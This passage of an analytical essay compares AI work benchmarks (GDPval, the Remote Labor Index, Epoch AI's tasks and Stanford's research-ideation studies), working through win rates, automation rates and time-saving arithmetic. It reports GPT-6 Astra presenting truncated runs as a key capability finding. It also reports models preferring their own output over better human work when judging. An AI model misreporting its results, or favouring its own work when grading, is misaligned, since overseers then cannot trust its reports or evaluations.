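The same reasoning applies to GPT-5's wins, which nobody graded again. GPT-5 won about 39% of comparisons, so we would expect a second grader to prefer the human's work in 14.6 / 39, or 37%, of those wins. Adding the reversed losses to GPT-5's win rate would therefore be wrong, because a second grader would probably reverse about as many wins.

The second grading may also have been less blind than the first. The published descriptions of the categories refer to "the model completion" and "the human", and one category involves disagreeing with the original grader. If the experts saw this wording, they knew which work was the AI's and that it had already lost. This could have made them harsher on GPT-5, but they still did not reject most of its work.

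Only losses got this second grading, so the results don't show how many of GPT-5's winning outputs were fit for use. A winning output only has to be better than one professional's deliverable, which might itself have had a serious mistake. There is also no comparable figure for how often the professionals' work was bad or catastrophic, so it's unclear whether GPT-5's 3% is worse than what employers already tolerate. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, which is a standard closer to practical use.

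### How much time a 39% win rate saves

According to OpenAI, the launch models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, not counting the time people spend checking and fixing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens when that time is included. In their scenario, a professional gives the task to the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

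speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

H is the time a professional takes, M is the model's time, R is the review time, and w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes and R is 109. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than a professional, so M is about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the professional has to redo 61% of the tasks:

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 / 360 = 1.12

The professional saves 44 minutes on an average task, so the 90-fold speed advantage falls to 12%. Trying the model saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R, which here requires a win rate above 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have made the professional slower.

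The formula treats every output that didn't win as useless. The second grading suggests that some were usable, since only about 29% of the losing outputs were bad or catastrophic. If the professional could use all the others, they would need to redo only about 18% of the tasks (0.61 × 0.29).

| Which outputs are usable | Tasks redone | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winning ones | 61% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
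| All except those graded bad or catastrophic | 18% | 185 minutes | 2.18 |
| All of them | 0% | 114 minutes | 3.56 |

This assumption alone makes the difference between saving a little time and saving more than half of it. The definition of w also doesn't mention ties. If the 39% covers only outright wins, the formula includes time for redoing work that was as good as the professional's, which understates the saving further.

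The second row, like the original formula, assumes that every winning output is usable. If some aren't, the saving is smaller. In the original calculation, the 12% gain disappears if 28% of the winning outputs are unusable.

The last row shows that review time becomes the main limit as models improve. If GPT-5.5's work took as long to produce and review as GPT-5's, its 84.9% would give a speed-up of about 2.3, and even a perfect model couldn't exceed 3.56. A faster model would hardly help, because the model's work takes less than five of the 114 minutes.

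Review time is uncertain. The 109 minutes is how long graders took when they first graded a task, with a human deliverable to compare against. A professional at work would have only the model's output, so they would have less to read but no finished example to check it against. If the output fails, some of the review time is still useful, because the professional has already read the request and the reference files.

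The estimate of human time is also shaky. It comes from reports by the experts who wrote the tasks, which other experts checked. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for the 220 public tasks is 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. With the longer average, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.24.

The calculation also uses one average win rate for all tasks, although models do worse on longer ones. Suppose that half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 55% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 23%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%. But most of the failures are now on the long tasks, so redoing them takes 295 minutes per task on average instead of 246. The speed-up falls from 1.12 to 0.99, so using the model no longer saves time.

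Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This raises GPT-5's speed-up to 1.39, but only if each attempt has an independent 39% chance of winning. On the same assumption, stopping after two attempts gives a speed-up of 1.21. If GPT-5 always fails on the same tasks, the second attempt only adds review time, and the speed-up falls to 0.94. The real figure for two attempts is probably between 0.94 and 1.21, and one could estimate it from the three attempts at each task.

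These figures exclude the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs were catastrophic, which is roughly one in 55 of all its outputs. If the professional uses every output not graded bad or catastrophic, the average saving is about $210 per task at the paper's wage rates. If reviewers missed all the catastrophic outputs, an average cost of about $11,500 per mistake would cancel the savings. If they caught nine out of ten, each missed mistake would have to cost about $115,000 on average to cancel them. A wrong diagnosis could cost that much, though a mistake in a rental clerk's spreadsheet is unlikely to.

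## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), evaluators decide whether a client would accept an agent's version of a freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. Agents do far worse on it than on GDPval, although the best score rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% in July 2026.

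### Projects from a freelance marketplace

In one project, a client wants to redesign a bathroom and refurnish an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and asks for three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views each. The client also wants six furniture layouts, a clean drawing of the floor plan, and separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The freelancer reported 22 hours of work, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI.

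Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, any input files and the professional's deliverable. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

Mazeika and colleagues got most of the projects by buying samples of past work from 358 freelancers they hired on the marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. These freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The researchers started with 550 projects and discarded those that were incomplete, needed conversations with the client, or produced files that evaluators couldn't open in a web browser. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Only ten are public, which makes it harder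 for developers to train on the test.

In most of these projects, a client asked for something and a freelancer then made it. RLI's briefs keep the client's original wording where possible, so they should favour the human's work much less than TripTailor's requests do. The freelancers still have some advantage, because they chose which old projects to sell, and the researchers kept only those where the freelancer's work would satisfy a client.

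### The evaluators' question

Evaluators read the brief, look at the professional's deliverable, and then rate the agent's on a three-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Counts as automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls short of the professional's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it | No |
| 2 | Satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
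| 3 | Meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work | Yes |

Three people rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. The human deliverable therefore sets a minimum standard, and an agent gets no extra credit for far exceeding it.

The scale has no rating for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still acceptable. The evaluators' training partly makes up for this with what Mazeika and colleagues call a "zone of acceptable error". If the human deliverable has small flaws or lacks something minor, evaluators should forgive similar flaws in the agent's. For the apartment, a slightly duller furniture layout could still get a 2, but a GDPval grader who noticed the difference would probably record a loss.

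In other ways the procedure is harder on agents. Evaluators know which deliverable came from the AI, and their training includes a list of common AI faults, such as inconsistent views of the same object. They can reject a deliverable as soon as they find a critical flaw. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour on GDPval.

To see whether this led to mistakes, the researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found no case where evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. If the true rate of such mistakes were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would contain none about 5% of the time:

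(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05

The check therefore rules out a high rate of wrongful rejections, but even a 5% rate would have been twice the best agent's score at launch.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because they rejected nearly everything. If that figure is an average over pairs of evaluators, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. A two-to-one vote means two of the three pairs disagree, so evaluators would have split on about 8.4% of deliverables (5.6% × 3/2). They accepted only 1.75% of the launch agents' work on average, so split votes would have been almost five times as common as acceptances. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

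### An Elo rating for work that fails

At launch, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six of 240 projects successfully. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two. These counts are too small to rank the agents reliably. The automation rate also gives no credit for partial success, so an empty file and a floor plan with one wrong wall both score zero.

Evaluators therefore also compared pairs of agents on the same project, using the professional's deliverable as an example of success. They judged which agent's work was closer to what a client would accept and which was better overall. The first judgment decides the comparison unless both deliverables are acceptable, in which case the second does. An agent can gain Elo points with unacceptable work if it is closer to acceptable than the other agent's.

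The researchers combined these results with the comparisons against professionals and fixed the human baseline at 1,000. The last column of the table shows the automation rate that each Elo rating implies under the standard Elo formula.

| Agent at launch | Automation rate | Elo | Rate implied by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | 4.1% |
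| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | 3.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues describe the Elo ratings and automation rates as fully compatible, but the automation rates implied by the Elo ratings are about two to four times the measured ones. A single set of ratings has to fit both contests between agents and contests with people, and it makes the agents look closer to people than they were. Manus would need an Elo rating of about 364, instead of 509, to match its automation rate. The Elo ratings are more useful for comparing agents. The 98-point gap between Manus and Gemini means evaluators should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, which is a clearer difference than Manus's six successes against Gemini's two.

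The verdicts behind the Elo ratings are also less consistent. Evaluators chose from three possible answers and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. But they picked opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score rose slowly for several months and then jumped in July 2026. The scores below come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page.

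| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (launch, October 2025) | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.80% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the post that announced the July results, also reports 15.8% for Fable 5. The post originally said 16.1%, in a passage that Human Progress quoted. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and the Center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, also report 16.1%.

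The two figures probably differ because of 22 missing projects. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government restricted access to it, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. Evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the restriction, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which adds that the score would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. The Chinese report 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) says that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. These numbers fit together if Fable 5 passed 35 of the first 218 projects:

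35 / 218 = 16.1%
35 / 240 = 14.6%
38 / 240 = 15.8%

Judging from the arithmetic, the Center seems to have finished the evaluation once access returned, with Fable 5 passing three of the last 22 projects. By July 29 the lower figure also appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), so 15.8% is the one to cite.

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 11% to 20%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be due to chance. No later results appear to be public, and newer models would probably score higher.

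Part of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. At launch, agents using Scale AI's computer-use setup had an hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety also set a spending limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The post gives no score for an older model in the new setup, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold rise came from the models.

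A client still wouldn't accept most of Fable 5's work, including the three deliverables shown in the post. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For the apartment, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the model.

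### What a 15.8% success rate would save

Mazeika and colleagues also measure "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the projects if each one goes to the cheapest option that produces acceptable work:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower of the human's price and the cheapest successful agent's cost) / (sum of the humans' prices)

If no agent succeeds, the formula uses the human's price. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, although a real client can't know in advance which projects an agent will complete.

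Suppose a client always tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if the attempt and checking its work together cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, that limit is about $32 for a project at the median price and $100 for one at the average price. An attempt that used the full $150 budget would save money only on projects priced above about $950, even if checking were free.

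The successful projects may also be cheaper than average. The six that Manus completed at launch were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average price. Six projects are too few to show a pattern, and the July post doesn't include this figure for Fable 5.

### GPT-5.2: 71% on GDPval, 2.5% on RLI

When the benchmarks launched, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied almost half of its comparisons on GDPval, while no agent passed 3% on RLI. Windfall Trust's *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1* attributed the gap to the content and context of the tasks. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval (50% wins and 21% ties). Scale Labs lists the same model on RLI at 2.5% with medium reasoning effort and 2.08% with default settings. The GDPval run used a higher effort setting, which may explain a little of the gap. Ties don't explain it, because GPT-5.2 won half of its GDPval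 comparisons outright.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio, 3D models and architecture |
| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals for the benchmark, based on their jobs | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and Office files | Images, video, audio, 3D and CAD files |
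| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs |
| Judges' question | Is the agent's work better, as good or worse? | Would a client accept it as they would the professional's? |
| Verdicts | Each one counts | The majority of three counts |

The kind of work is probably the main reason. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. They excluded whole categories rather than individual projects that an agent had solved. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. If a quarter of the projects had been writing tasks, and GPT-5.2 had done as well on them as it did on GDPval, its automation rate would have been about 20% instead of 2.5%.

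File types matter because an agent can reread a report it has written, but has much more trouble checking whether an animation moves smoothly or a building's design is consistent from one view to the next. In a sample of about 400 evaluations at launch, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some had more than one fault. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Agents' successes included separating vocals from music, making image-based ads, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

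Project length seems to matter less. When the Center grouped RLI projects by how long they took a professional, agents did about as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. An agent may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding work that would take a person hours. However, Brand and Burnham give the longer projects as one reason for RLI's low scores, and win rates on GDPval did fall as tasks got longer. Each model had at most 38 successes on RLI, so a moderate effect of length could have gone undetected.

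A third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review also suggests that task length alone doesn't determine how well AI does. Mercor's APEX-Agents consists of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, although GDPval's tasks are longer. The comparison is loose because a model grades APEX-Agents against a rubric, and the benchmark's designers tried to make the tasks hard for AI.

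Incomplete instructions don't explain the gap either, because both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs and little else, and reviewers checked the briefs of both. But RLI's clients ask for some qualities that are hard to put into words, such as playfulness in an advertisement or elegance in a ring, so an agent can follow every instruction and still produce work that no client would want.

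RLI's method of combining votes lowers its scores only slightly in absolute terms. If 8.4% of launch deliverables got a split vote and 1.75% won a majority, individual evaluators must have accepted between 3.4% and 4.6% on average. Counting each verdict separately, as GDPval does, would have roughly doubled the average score but left it below 5%. Asking evaluators which deliverable they prefer, instead of whether a client would accept the agent's work, would probably not help the agents much, since work that no client would accept rarely beats work that a client has paid for.

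### Did the agents have the right tools?

Brand and Burnham argue that the early RLI results probably understated what the models could do. They criticise the one-hour limit and the lack of suitable software. The agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Another setup strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Google's Veo 3, so their videos had that model's flaws, such as garbled text.

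The RLI team replied that it had since installed more software and greatly extended the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested with both changes and still scored only about 4%, so they weren't enough on their own. It's still unclear how much the setup matters, because the July setup added the critic and larger budgets, and nobody has published a test of each change separately.

The setup could explain some of the gap with GDPval, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.2 would have needed to pass about 170 RLI projects instead of six to match its GDPval score, and even Fable 5, a newer model with far more resources, passed only 38. Brand and Burnham also think GDPval may understate some models' performance, since OpenAI tested Claude through the ordinary Claude web app.

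They also worry that the judges on both benchmarks might respond to superficial qualities instead of thinking like a paying customer. They note that in RLI's methodology, evaluators are only told to take the view of a reasonable client. But the paper's appendix also describes training videos, written guidance on common mistakes, and repeated audits of the evaluators' work. Evaluators still don't pay for the deliverable or have to use it, so a hidden fault in a 3D model wouldn't affect them.

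### What a high score would mean

Scale AI says it chose freelance work to test whether an AI can be the freelancer, not just help with parts of a project. Brand and Burnham think RLI's tasks are more realistic than GDPval's because they come from real projects, but that even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could replace whole jobs. On both benchmarks, the agent gets one complete request and hands in one result, without asking questions, dealing with a company's unwritten policies or responding to feedback. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people will spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

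Clark draws a stronger conclusion from the same trend, betting that AI systems will gain economically useful skills faster than people can find new things to do better than AI. He also asks what will happen to online employment when the automation rate reaches 80%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% supports his expectation that AI systems will gain these skills quickly. But RLI can't test how fast people will find new things to do, because its projects are fixed and it doesn't measure what people do with the time they save.

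The lack of feedback could also make agents look worse than they would in practice. A client who liked everything about the ring except its prongs would normally ask for a revision, but an RLI evaluator has to reject the ring. The researchers could measure the difference by giving agents one round of comments from the evaluator and judging the revised work.

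## Epoch AI's own tasks: a rubric set at the standard of an employee

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review of GDPval and RLI, also tests agents on work that its own staff do. Its graders score the agent's output against a rubric rather than comparing it with a person's, but they set the rubric so that 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. In October 2026, the two leading models averaged 65%.

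### A draft with forty comments

The project began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks that people at Epoch had already done. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one, and judged each result by whether he would use it.

He wouldn't use any of them. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions differed greatly from the real model's. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into the newsletter platform Substack and made up the footnotes.

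The third task was to write an article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5 got two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, whereas RLI's agents get none. It added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. This was one article by a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how much feedback would help on RLI.

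Ho ran the experiment because GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained small. He argued that benchmarks need quick, automatic grading, which limits them to tidy tasks. People grade GDPval, so his point about grading doesn't apply to it. But its tasks do give the agent everything it needs, which real work often doesn't.

### Eleven tasks, one attempt each

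In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Epoch graded the results by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the score as the share of rubric items an output met, where each item is a requirement that a human employee's work would have to meet. Epoch AI has advertised for a researcher on practical evaluations who would find the tasks, devise the rubrics, and update both as AI improves.

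Epoch uses human work to guide this process. For a graphic design task, Epoch gave the model many examples of its published style, and an Epoch designer did the same task. The designer's chart shows what acceptable work looks like, but the agent's score doesn't depend on beating it.

A full score on TravelPlanner means only that an itinerary breaks none of the listed rules. A score of 100% on Epoch AI's tasks is meant to show that the organisation would accept the work, although this depends on whether the rubric covers everything that matters.

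### The experiment that ran out of tokens

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. One of GPT-6 Astra's failures came in a pilot experiment, a small trial to test whether a larger study would work.

The experiment tested other language models, and GPT-6 Astra had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. It set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs were cut off before giving an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

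Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly if it could always finish, but the length limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random. If the experiment counts those runs as wrong, the model's measured accuracy falls to 62%. A weaker model that gets 70% right with shorter answers would then appear better. A researcher could find the fault by reading a few of the empty runs and repeating them with a larger budget.

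A grader using a rubric can record where this work went wrong. They might find that the question was sensible, the code ran and the report was clear, but the budget and the conclusion failed. A grader making a pairwise comparison would record only a loss if they noticed the problem. If they missed it, they might prefer this work for its confident report and surprising finding.

But the percentage may not reflect how serious the error is. Suppose the rubric had 20 equally weighted items and the report failed three of them because of the mistake: setting a suitable budget, investigating the empty runs, and drawing a sound conclusion. The report would still score 85%, although its main finding was false. A report that scored 70% because it lacked six minor details might be much more useful. Weighting the essential items more heavily would reduce this problem, but somebody has to decide how much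 each item matters.

### A cluttered chart

Fable 5.1's graphic had a different fault. It contained too much information to communicate effectively, while the Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The many examples of Epoch's style didn't prevent this.

A rubric could distinguish an accurate but crowded graphic, which an editor can fix by deleting labels, from one with the wrong data, which the editor has to rebuild.

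Applying the rubric here also requires a person. A script can count the labels on a chart, but a chart with many labels can still be clear. The designer's version helps by showing how much a reader could do without.

Hong and colleagues found the same division across the other tasks. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

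### Why 65% is a failed task

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier rubric items, and a person still has to find and fix every mistake. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them.

The arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a task has 20 items, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

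| Average share of items met | Tasks with every item met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real failures tend to occur together, so the true shares of completed tasks would probably be higher, but the pattern would remain. A model's average score can rise a long way before it completes many tasks, and then a few more points can mean it completes many more. Hong and colleagues offer this threshold as a possible reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores.

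Their argument is strongest if the aim is to hand over a task without checking it. But a partly successful output can still save time. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and reviewing the agent's version takes two. If the unmet rubric items represent 35% of the work, fixing them takes three and a half hours, and the employee saves four and a half. If those items are the hard ones and represent 75% of the work, the employee saves only half an hour. The agent could score 65% in both cases, so a rubric would have to record repair time to show which one applies.

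Epoch partly automated the basic-chart step of one task and removed the task from the evaluation, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but it also lowers the scores and makes models more likely to fail every remaining task. RLI similarly left out writing projects.

### The November update

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task in November either. Epoch again tested six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%.

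If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in less than a month, while OpenAI's gained none. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center but fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. Whether AI does this task "as well as a person" therefore depends on which person it is compared with, just as a win rate depends on the reference.

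The scores also differ from those on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, despite their 17-point gap on Epoch's tasks. The October leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on Epoch's tasks, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 99% probability, based on the index, that GPT-6 Astra is more capable.

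Some of this may be chance, because 11 tasks is a very small sample. If the November test also had 11 tasks, the 17-point gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the two models' scores was below about 25 points. If one model did exceptionally well on a couple of tasks, the standard deviation could be higher than that.

Failing all 11 tasks also doesn't rule out that a model could take over almost a quarter of similar tasks, since a model that could meet the standard on 24% of them would still fail 11 in a row about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the 11 as a random sample, but Epoch chose them and removed one kind of task that a model could already do. The tasks all come from one small research organisation, so the results can't show how the same models would do in a hospital or a law firm.

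### Would Epoch's staff score 100%?

The 100% mark is a standard for the work, and it may be higher than what employees usually achieve on their own. By the same arithmetic as in the table, an employee who met 95% of the items would meet every item on only 36% of 20-item tasks.

Employees can also get help before their work is final. Epoch AI notes in its February article that Ho usually gets many useful comments from others when he writes. An employee can revise a first draft without having failed at the job, but an agent in the October test had to meet the standard in one attempt. Epoch could make the comparison fairer by having employees do the same tasks without feedback, then giving the graders both sets of work unlabelled.

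That would also show how much Epoch's own taste affects the scores. Its graders know what the organisation likes, which helps in deciding whether Epoch can automate a task, but readers elsewhere might be happy with a denser chart or a different style of report. The graders may also be harsher on work they know came from a machine, although Epoch's decision to hand over some of its chart-making suggests it is willing to accept AI work that is good enough.

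A rubric also doesn't show which output a colleague would prefer. Its scale stops at 100%, so a model could become better than Epoch's designers without this showing in its score, whereas GDPval's win rate would keep rising.

### Models preferred their own output

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent choosing between its own draft and a colleague's could therefore discard the better one. If Epoch had used the models to grade the work, the results might have looked much closer to the human standard.

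This may be because a model favours text or graphics that resemble what it would produce, or because it can't see what makes the human's work better. The second explanation would fit the pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra had access to the failed runs and still misread them. A model that misses a fault while doing the work may also miss it when judging the work.

Epoch could test these explanations by asking each model to compare the human's work with *another* model's output. If the model preferred that output as often as it had preferred its own, the cause would be a taste or blind spot that the models share. If it had preferred its own more often, that would point to self-preference, which researchers have also studied in controlled experiments.

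The finding may help explain why the models relied on their first attempts. An agent that overrates its draft has little reason to start again, and asking it to review its own work may not help much. A separate critic might do better, but only if it doesn't miss the same flaws.

Another Epoch test measures the result of the research, so it doesn't depend on graders' tastes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a machine learning technique as effective as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's performance gains.

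That 15% isn't comparable with the 65% on Epoch's office tasks. An agent can earn rubric points for competent routine work, such as clean code and a clear report. But when the score is the improvement over an existing method, an agent that competently reproduces that method gets zero.

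## Research plans: judged on paper, then after being carried out

GDPval's graders judge finished work by looking at it, and TripTailor's judges rate trips that nobody takes. Researchers can test a research plan further by running the experiments and seeing whether the idea works. A group at Stanford University did this with plans written by people and by a language model. Reviewers rated the model's plans higher on paper, but that lead disappeared after other researchers carried the plans out.

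### How the 2024 study hid who wrote what

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as safety, maths or factual accuracy. For each human proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

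The people had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. The agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked these by having a model compare them in pairs over five rounds. For a third group of 49 proposals, one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand.

To keep reviewers from recognising the machine's writing, the researchers used one template for every proposal, covering the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style and format, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals kept all their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

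The AI proposals were still longer after the rewriting, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later collected over 6,000 blind comparisons between models' research proposals in *Ideation Arena*. When two systems were about equally strong, the judges preferred the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, so length may have helped the AI slightly in the Stanford study too.

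### More novel, perhaps less feasible

Seventy-nine NLP researchers wrote 298 reviews, with two to four for each proposal. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five measures.

| Average score | Human | AI | AI, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
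| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI's proposals as more novel, and the difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. The difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

The human proposals weren't the best these researchers could do. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent's proposals were selected as the best of thousands.

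The table compares the averages of two groups, so it doesn't show how often an AI proposal beat a human one. We can estimate this if the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve. The probability that a random AI proposal scores higher than a random human one is then

P = Φ( (m_AI − m_human) / sqrt(s_AI² + s_human²) )

where m is a group's mean, s is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With one average score per proposal, the novelty means are 5.62 and 4.86 and the standard deviations 1.39 and 1.26, so P is about 66%. For the overall score it is 53%, and for feasibility 45%. Even the clear lead in novelty therefore means that the human proposal would score higher about one time in three.

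Matched pairs would also have removed some noise, because the same reviewers would have scored both plans for the same problem. Si and colleagues got part of this benefit by looking at the 70 reviewers who had scored both kinds of proposal. These reviewers gave the AI's proposals 0.94 points more for novelty on average. But two proposals on a topic as broad as factual accuracy can address different problems, so a higher score may reflect a better choice of problem or a better plan for solving it.

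### 43 projects, 103 hours each

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose topics and then received a random proposal on one of them, with no indication of who had written it. They had three months and could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

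They spent 103 hours each on average, or about 4,400 hours in total, and handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
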